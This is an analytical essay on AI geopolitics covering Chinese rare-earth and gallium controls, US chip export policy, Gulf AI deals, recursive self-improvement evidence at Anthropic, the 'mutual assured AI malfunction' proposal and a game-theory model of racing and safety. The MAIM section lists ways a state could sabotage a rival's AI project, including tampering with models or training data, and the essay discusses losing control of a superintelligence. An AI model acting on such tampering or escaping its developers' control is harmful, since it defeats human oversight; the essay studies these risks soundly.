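China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of both, and of antimony, to the United States in retaliation for President Biden's wider chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* lists them as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or temporarily closed plants. Beijing then granted enough licences for exports to recover.

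The October 2025 controls went much further. Beijing added five more rare earths, along with processing equipment and technology, and claimed authority over goods made abroad, as the United States had done for years under its Foreign Direct Product Rule. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. Officials would have decided case by case on licences for materials used to make advanced chips.

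Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of that month, and in November 2025 China suspended its October rare-earth controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for about a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of the ban to 27 January.

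Several Chinese export restrictions have stayed in force throughout. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that exporters still need the licences introduced in April 2025. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, confirms that Beijing also still bans all exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to American military users. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals to US* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses that China has postponed restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its system of control.

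Licensing alone can do a lot of damage, as China's yttrium exports during the truce show. Yttrium, one of the seven elements, protects turbine blades in aircraft engines and in gas power stations, which many American data centres rely on for electricity. UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*, which relays trade data, puts Chinese exports of yttrium oxide at about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 average. A tonne costs about $9,000 in China and $1.15 million in Europe. Japan received 4,000 kilograms in September 2026, down from 51,000 a year earlier.

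The outright ban had uneven effects while it lasted. American imports of germanium metal fell by 67 percent in 2025, which Tolcin attributes to the ban. But imports of gallium metal more than doubled, at a price about 30 percent higher. Since China makes nearly all the world's primary gallium, much of that metal had probably left China earlier or passed through another country. Other customers can resell what they buy, which weakens a ban aimed at one buyer just as it weakens American chip controls.

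### What the minerals bought in chip policy

The clearest American concessions came in 2025. In May the Commerce Department stopped sales of chip-design software to China, and in July it allowed them again as part of the deal that restored rare-earth shipments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said in July that the administration had included sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in the trade deal over magnets. In September the department extended its trade blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of the companies on it. China announced its broad October controls ten days later, and after the truce Washington suspended the subsidiary rule for a year.

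Lutnick, one of the officials responsible for the H20 reversal, cited rare earths as a reason for it. The reversal had looked like an attempt to gain revenue and market share, and those motives may also have contributed. A country that wants to deny chips to a rival has to withstand the rival's retaliation, and in 2025 the United States could not do so for long.

China's leverage from rare earths had limits. China did not obtain Blackwell chips, and in November 2026 Washington restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies a few days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but it extended the minerals truce eight days after the rule came out.

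Beijing may have held back because retaliation would also have hurt China. In a syndicated report carried by NDTV, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, advised Beijing to hold off on new rare-earth controls, saying that they would wreck the truce and that China badly needs to prevent further American export controls. The two-month extensions preserve the threat of retaliation. Both expire before 17 February, the deadline for data centres that already serve restricted Chinese customers, so Beijing will have to decide on its mineral controls before it knows how strictly Washington intends to enforce the rental rule. The Trump administration complicated that decision on 25 November by announcing plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

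Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that both governments have overused supply chains as weapons, and that "escalate to de-escalate" now produces collateral damage without stable leverage. The record since 2025 supports his claim about damage but is more mixed on leverage. China did get the software, the H20 chip and a year's relief for its subsidiaries, but it has not got a lasting American commitment to stop adding controls.

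### How long China's mineral leverage can last

Rare-earth refining outside China has begun to grow. According to IEA figures cited by Enlit, the leading supplier's share of refining fell from more than 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025 because of new plants in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. The IEA projects that existing plants outside China and their planned expansions would meet about half of the rest of the world's demand for mined magnet rare earths in 2035, a quarter of its demand for refining, and less than a fifth of its demand for magnets.

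Closing the gap would take about $60 billion over ten years. Governments could afford that, but private investors have good reasons to hesitate. In its July 2026 outlook on critical minerals, the IEA found that refineries outside the dominant country cost 20 to more than 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Chinese producers could also undercut these refineries. China can make 1.6 million kilograms of gallium a year but made 900,000 in 2025, so it could flood the market with many times what every other country makes. A new American gallium plant would probably need a guaranteed price or a government customer to stay in business.

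Stockpiles are a quicker form of protection. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's supply of magnet rare earths at a net cost of about $200 million a year. Trump announced Project Vault, an American stockpile of critical minerals, early in 2026 (USGS, 2026). A full stockpile would not end the dependence, but it would give Washington a year to respond to an embargo, whereas in 2025 carmakers were shutting down within weeks. China's leverage is probably strongest now and should weaken slowly into the 2030s, much as American chip controls are likely to weaken as Huawei expands.

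### Lithography machines and leading-edge chips

The chokepoints that allies control are harder to get around. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* puts the price of each machine at roughly $380 million and argues that ASML gives the Netherlands an effective veto over an irreplaceable step in chipmaking.

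The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from China since 2019, largely because Washington pressed it to. Washington could hardly have imposed the ban without Dutch consent, but the Dutch would also have trouble selling the machines against American wishes, because the light sources come from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego. ASML also depends on two German companies, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers.

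China has spent $150 billion, partly to replace this technology, and is still several generations behind, according to the World Economic Forum's essay. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produces EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, ASML's monopoly will protect the American lead for several more years, but not permanently.

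TSMC took about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and made around nine-tenths of the most advanced chips. According to the World Economic Forum's essay, the United States is spending nearly $12 billion to replicate this production in Arizona, and the plants there will be a generation behind Taiwan's by the time they are all running. Taiwan's government wants the gap to last, and its "N-2" rule requires TSMC's plants abroad to stay two generations behind the company's best process in Taiwan.

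The gap matters less for AI than it may seem, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not use TSMC's newest process. The first Arizona plant produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025, but the wafers then had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Another company, Amkor, plans to start packaging chips in Arizona in 2028. Until Arizona can do both steps on a large scale, a blockade of Taiwan would cut off the supply of American-made AI chips as well as Taiwanese ones. TSMC expects Arizona eventually to have about 30 percent of its capacity for processes of two nanometres and below, which would still leave most of it in Taiwan.

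Analysts disagree about how much power this gives Taiwan. In the DigiChina forum, Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that Trump cannot downgrade support for the island without endangering America's own AI ambitions. Feifei Hung of the Asia Society replies, in effect, that Washington already treats Taiwan's security as a bargaining chip in talks where Taiwan has no seat. Both descriptions fit early 2026. To keep American goodwill, Taiwan made a trade deal in which its companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. But it could still refuse to give up its central position in chipmaking. When Lutnick called for 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States, Taiwan's vice premier said it was impossible.

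Dependence on Taiwan is awkward for Beijing too. Powers-Riggs observes that if China accepted large numbers of Nvidia's H200s, its AI industry would rely more heavily on factories on an island it claims as its territory.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Partners with money and electricity want chips, and the Biden administration tried to ration chips through a single worldwide system. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 during the administration's last week in office, sorted every country into one of three tiers.

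The top tier, the United States and 18 close partners including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, had almost unrestricted access. The bottom tier, which included China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, had almost none. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

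Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit was equivalent to 50,000 H100s, half the number in xAI's original Colossus data centre. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the limit. A local company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance that rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. American cloud companies with a general authorisation could put no more than 7 percent of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country, and had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

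The formula would have let many countries use AI while keeping most frontier clusters in top-tier countries. It would also have extended some precautions abroad by requiring large buyers to protect their data centres against theft, and developers to get a licence before sending the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. But it showed Poland and Switzerland that Washington trusted them less than their neighbours, and it gave middle-tier countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

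In May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, complaining that it insulted dozens of friendly countries. The administration did not formally rescind it until November 2026. That same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security revived part of the idea on a smaller scale by requiring licences for advanced chips going to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

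### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Trump replaced the formula with individual deals. In Abu Dhabi in May 2025, he and the Emirati president announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati company, would build it, and American companies would run much of the compute. OpenAI and several partners took on the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to tighten its rules against the diversion of chips.

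Reuters reported that the two governments had discussed delivering 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them to G42. If each chip were a B200, with a TPP of 36,000, one year's delivery would have been about 23 times the three-year cap for an ordinary middle-tier country.

Deliveries moved more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, subject to security and reporting conditions. If each chip uses about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, G42's 35,000 would use roughly 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the planned campus's power capacity. Builders were then working on the first gigawatt and planned to open 200 megawatts of it in 2026.

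Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with Washington that month, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited and raised a pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. Humain planned data centres with Nvidia, AMD and xAI. As with the Emirati campus, the announced plans were far larger than the approved chip shipments.

The IEA records that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war with Iran disrupted supplies of helium, which chipmakers need. The Gulf's data centres are also within range of Iranian missiles, so compute that is moved there for cheap energy is harder to defend than compute in Texas.

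### The export programme and Pax Silica

The administration offers other partners a similar exchange on a smaller scale. Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign customers. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and government lenders can help finance them. The administration wants foreign governments to adopt a whole American system before Chinese companies can sell them a Chinese one.

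The State Department launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative, in December 2025. Its founding declaration commits members to cooperate on supply chains from minerals to AI models and to reduce "coercive dependencies", a phrase plainly aimed at China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the early participants, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined in the first months of 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing, and Taiwan came as a guest. The declaration is not legally binding and does not itself add refining capacity, so its value depends on whether members jointly finance mines, magnet plants and factories.

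### Who depends on whom

Supporters of these arrangements think they extend American dominance, because customers who would find it expensive to switch also need Washington's permission for each new generation of chips. The World Economic Forum's essay endorses this reasoning, arguing that the United States never owned the whole supply chain and drew its advantage from holding key points in it, such as software and chip designs. Gulf money also pays for data centres in the United States.

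Critics in both American parties think the United States also depends on the Gulf. A partner that hosts a large share of an American developer's compute, and owns shares in that developer, can use that position to seek concessions. The critics also worry that advanced chips in the Gulf could reach China, with which G42 had close ties until it cut them under American pressure. They object, too, to placing strategic infrastructure under monarchies that keep good relations with Beijing.

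The size of the projects suggests that neither side's leverage is overwhelming. Based on Rhodium Group's figures, the United States will have somewhat less than 140 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, so even a finished five-gigawatt campus would add only about 4 percent. The UAE could not coerce the whole American industry by withholding that capacity, though it could cause serious trouble for one company that had planned around it. Washington can stop future shipments but cannot easily take back installed chips. Because chips age within a few years, a partner that lost access would fall behind gradually. That gives the United States real influence over the Gulf states, but not the dominance the Action Plan promised, because Washington has to keep supplying them to keep the influence.

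### What middle powers want, and what they can get

Governments outside the two superpowers mostly say they want a choice of suppliers and some capacity of their own. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies. As early as 2018, the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that some countries would become vassal states of the United States or China. By 2023, more than 60 countries had AI strategies, according to *Vassals vs. Rivals* (Chavez, 2023). One of the first products of these efforts was the UAE's language model Falcon, which its developers trained on Amazon's cloud.

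Full AI sovereignty would mean controlling every layer from minerals to applications. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, considers this implausible for any state except perhaps the United States and China, however much it spends. Other states can choose whom to depend on, how many suppliers to keep and on what terms, which he calls managed dependency. He thinks most of them need not build frontier models, because open-weight models, many of them Chinese, give them good enough AI within months.

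The World Economic Forum's essay extends the argument to China. It argues that if a country with China's capital, market and two decades of industrial planning still cannot make an EUV machine, smaller countries have no chance. The conclusion is hard to dispute for smaller countries, but for China "not before 2030" is a safer claim than "never". The Shenzhen prototype, if Reuters described it correctly, is a step along the path to self-sufficiency that Rhodium Group considers credible for China.

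The essay advises governments to become indispensable at one layer, as the Dutch did with lithography. Few countries can follow that advice, because ASML took decades to reach its position and the number of chokepoints is limited. It also offers less protection than the essay suggests, because a country can retaliate at the layer it holds but still goes without the material it has been denied. Japan has a near monopoly in some of the speciality chemicals that chipmakers need, yet it still ran short of yttrium after China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026.

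Chatham House, the British think tank, is more hopeful for the middle powers. It expects rising defence budgets, distrust of both superpowers and a possible collapse in the value of American AI companies to create a market with more than two centres, though it calls this scenario speculative. The United States and China still have most of the research, money and compute. Cheaper models would help smaller countries use AI before helping them build it.

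More independent suppliers would make it harder for any one government to dominate AI. They would also complicate safety precautions, because an agreement between the United States and China on testing or pausing would not bind a capable developer in France, the UAE or India. For now, nearly all such developers need chips that TSMC makes with ASML's machines, which gives the United States and its allies a practical way to insist on safety conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule included some security rules for this purpose, but it was replaced by individual deals whose terms depend on what each pair of governments agrees to.

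## The Superintelligence Strategy proposal and whether rivals would let one country pull ahead

Close competitors and foreign suppliers have so far kept any one country from dominating AI. These checks work only if other governments have time to respond when one country pulls ahead. If AI took over the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months might become a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could copy the leader or cut off its chips. This possibility is the strongest objection to the claim that no country can control AI. As of 4 December 2026, AI is speeding up research in at least one American company, but the published evidence does not show that this speedup can sustain itself.

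### How four months could become forty

Suppose an American developer is four months ahead of a Chinese one and both progress at the same pace. The American developer then builds a system that makes its research ten times faster. The Chinese developer needs four months to build an equivalent system. In that time the American developer makes 4 × 10 = 40 months of progress at the old pace, so its lead grows to 40 months. If capability doubles every six months at the old pace, a four-month lead makes the American system about 1.6 times as capable as the Chinese one, and a 40-month lead makes it about 100 times as capable.

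Once the Chinese developer has its own tenfold speed-up, the gap stops growing. It can then make the same 40 months of progress in four months, so the lead measured in calendar time has been four months throughout.

The tenfold figure comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times faster than a person. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They call this process an intelligence recursion, and an "intelligence explosion" if it goes fast enough and does not soon level off.

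The result depends on how much the follower speeds up in the meantime. If the leader is *g* months ahead and speeds up by a factor of *s* while the follower speeds up by a factor of *f*, the leader makes *g* × *s* / *f* months of progress at the old pace before the follower reaches the point where the leader's speed-up began.

| Change to the example | Leader's progress before the follower reaches the same point |
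|---|---|
| None | 40 months |
| Weaker AI already makes the follower's research three times faster | 13 months |
| A spy gives the follower the original system after one month | 10 months |
| A shortage of chips limits the leader's speed-up to twofold | 8 months |

Leaked methods and researchers who change jobs would shorten the gap, as theft would. Real speed-ups also arrive gradually, which gives a follower time to benefit from them, for example by renting the leader's older models. A chip shortage would help China less than the table suggests, because it would slow both sides, and a Chinese developer that stole the system would have less compute to run it on.

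### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Automating all the research would not guarantee it, because each discovery can make the next one harder to find. In their model, progress accelerates by itself only if

*r* × *e* × 6.5 > 1.

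The return to research, *r*, is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the economists set *r* at 1. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, when training becomes about 2.7 times more efficient. The least certain quantity is *e*, the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

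Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is a 9 percent productivity gain for each point that a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, and conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

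The conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. If training efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate listed, while research effort triples, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. If research effort has grown faster than assumed, the threshold is higher. That is also plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

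Seven weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided new evidence. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's confidential research and unreleased models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the models' benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

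80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's full range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor.) Anthropic has promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. It said in August that its models had not reached that point. METR's range runs from below that point to above it. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

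The two studies are compatible. Anthropic kept adding compute while its progress sped up, so its faster pace does not show that the loop would run with fixed resources. Staff reports suggest that it may be getting closer to doing so. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If fewer than five index points separate the two models, the reported gain grew by more than 15 percent per point. But informal polls on Slack, an office messaging service, are weak evidence, and people can produce much more code without finding better methods much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as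 in 2021–2025, but also that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable".

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a spurt of progress could end. AI may first improve the parts of training where a computer can easily check the result, and some of those have little room for improvement. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its efficiency. Progress would then be limited by the parts that AI cannot improve. Experiments also need chips, and by one estimate accounted for about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

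With METR's figure of 1.9, the four-month lead in the example would equal just under eight months of progress at the old pace, far less than forty, and it would equal even less if Chinese developers also sped up. The United States may be further ahead than comparisons of public models indicate, because METR's evidence included three better models that Anthropic had not released.

### From faster research to power over a rival

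A leader would still have to turn its research into power over a country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure all at once, but those rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too. Only a strategic monopoly clearly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

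To neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, AI might have to locate every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. Sensors and interceptors also have to be built, and China is better at manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues expect fast progress first in tasks such as software and mathematics, so an overwhelming advantage in hacking seems closer than the ability to carry out a nuclear disarming strike. A hacking advantage would still be serious, and a government might act on its fear of a disarming strike even if that fear were mistaken.

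### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues replied in March 2025 that China would not wait for such a project to succeed. They argued that China would be in danger, along with everyone else, if the Americans lost control of a superintelligence, and would be at the Americans' mercy if they kept control. China would therefore have a reason to disable the project either way, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one.

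They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. A government would have several ways to carry out the threat:

1. spying on the developer;
2. secretly tampering with its models, training data or chips;
3. openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply with hackers;
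4. bombing the data centre;
5. threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this standoff is already the default between the superpowers, and that it can hold without a treaty as long as both sides recognise it. The paper says it does not advocate attacks, just as analysts of mutual assured destruction did not advocate nuclear war. It presents the standoff as a way to buy time. In its plan, countries would eventually develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits.

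If *Superintelligence Strategy* is right, no country can win by racing, because its rivals would use force to stop it. The argument depends on whether rivals can see the project, agree on what is forbidden, do enough damage to stop the project, and avoid a war.

### Would the threat work?

Rivals could probably find a large project. Big data centres are visible from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Rivals would find it much harder to tell how far the project had got. METR had interviews, internal test scores and Anthropic's cooperation, and its estimate of the speed-up still ranged from a factor of 1.3 to 3. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information. An agency with good enough access to judge the project might also be able to steal the model, and theft could serve its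 government better than sabotage.

It is also unclear where the red line would be. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. At Anthropic, assisted research is gradually becoming more autonomous. People still direct the work, according to The Indian Express, but METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. Each step will be small, and a rival would have to explain why a particular step justified an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that defining thresholds is a "wicked" problem with no purely technical solution. They propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building a forbidden model, and expect the threat of sabotage to make governments accept them. Governments may accept them, but the two sides would then need the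 kind of detailed agreement that the standoff was supposed to make unnecessary. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic cited in *Triple Risk*, wrote in April 2025 about the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that the leading country could not protect its data centres. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Sabotage by hackers could also go unnoticed, because training runs often go wrong anyway.

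But destroying a data centre would not end the project. The developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere and move to other data centres, and its researchers would still know their methods. *Triple Risk* doubts that cyberattacks would eliminate a programme. The penalty is also mild compared with that for starting a nuclear war, which can destroy a government's cities. A government whose training run fails loses time and money and can try again. Still, a follower that is four months behind may need only a four-month delay, so sabotage is more promising as a way to keep up than as a way to stop a rival permanently.

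The risk of escalation makes the more violent threats hard to believe. The proposal's example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. *Triple Risk* argues that it is hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity, and cites Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. It adds that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is nearly there. Yet it argues that they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival was plainly going through an intelligence explosion.

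History gives the doubters some support. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself mentions that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it, although China had no bomb to retaliate with until 1964. The paper proposes to limit the danger by making the sequence of responses clear in advance, building data centres far from cities, and developing better cyberattacks so that attackers don't need missiles. Those steps would make an attack less deadly but could also make it more tempting.

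A state that openly tries to dominate AI should expect interference, but its rivals cannot be confident of stopping it. The threat of sabotage may also weaken precautions, because a developer that expects it has reasons to hide its work and finish quickly.

### The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, but this did not let it dictate terms. The Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe during those years and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had only about 50 bombs. A country with the best AI model could have a similar problem if it had too few chips, drones or interceptors to make use of it.

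The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb by copying it. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on American designs, and the first Soviet bomb closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union did not sabotage the American programme, and the United States did not attack the Soviet one, even though the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. This precedent suggests that rivals are more likely to catch up with a leader than to disable its project. Mutual assured destruction came later, when both sides had large arsenals.

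Washington also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations for an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would have surrendered its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. The same disagreement could arise over AI. The leading country would want inspections in place before it slowed down, while a country trying to catch up would suspect that the inspections were meant to keep it behind.

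Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat of all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because carrying it out would be so catastrophic. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres lacks credibility for the same reason. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers turned to treaties limiting nuclear tests and arsenals, and Ferguson recommends a similar détente for AI.

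AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that weaken the comparison. American aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet test within a week, but a breakthrough in automated research might leave no trace outside the company that made it. Unlike the bombs, which governments owned, most frontier models belong to private companies that sell access to them abroad. AI might also help its owner design the next model, which a bomb cannot do. If AI research did become self-sustaining, a four-year monopoly could matter far more than it did in the 1940s, and a country that was behind could not assume it would catch up as the Soviet Union did.

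A bomb also cannot escape from the people who built it, though Hendrycks and colleagues recall that scientists on the Manhattan Project worried the first test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of ten percent or more of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

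## A model of racing and safety, and an experiment that tests it

Even careful officials may prefer risking a disaster to falling behind. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can show how careful competitors end up in a dangerous race and what would keep them out of it. As of 4 December 2026, economists had developed the theory much further than anyone had tested it.

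### Two teams that know each other's strength

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

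A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, one ahead of the other in capability by a gap Δ, and both know it. Once the leader has chosen safety *s*, the follower has two options:

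1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and a safe win by the leader is worth 1 − *e* to the follower, so the follower expects (1 − *e*)*s*.
2. It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and expects a payoff of just under *s* − Δ.

The follower holds back as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants the safest AI it can still win with, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

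| Gap Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of 0.3 and do better than the 0.25 it would get by holding back.

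Hostility raises the risk because a follower that fears the leader's victory will accept a greater chance of disaster to prevent it, and the leader must then cut its precautions to stay ahead. A close race raises the risk because the follower needs to give up only a little safety to take the lead. The follower never overtakes in this model, so a leading country could become careless because of what its rival might do, even if the rival does nothing.

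The formula also describes only the best case, which is the one Armstrong and colleagues report. If both teams choose at the same moment, less safe outcomes are stable too, meaning neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. If the leader expects the follower to take no precautions, for example, it cannot raise its safety above 0.2 without losing.

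### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Near μ = 0, skill matters very little, and the only stable outcome is no safety at all. The table gives the average chance of disaster from their formulas, with μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
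|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But extra teams can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

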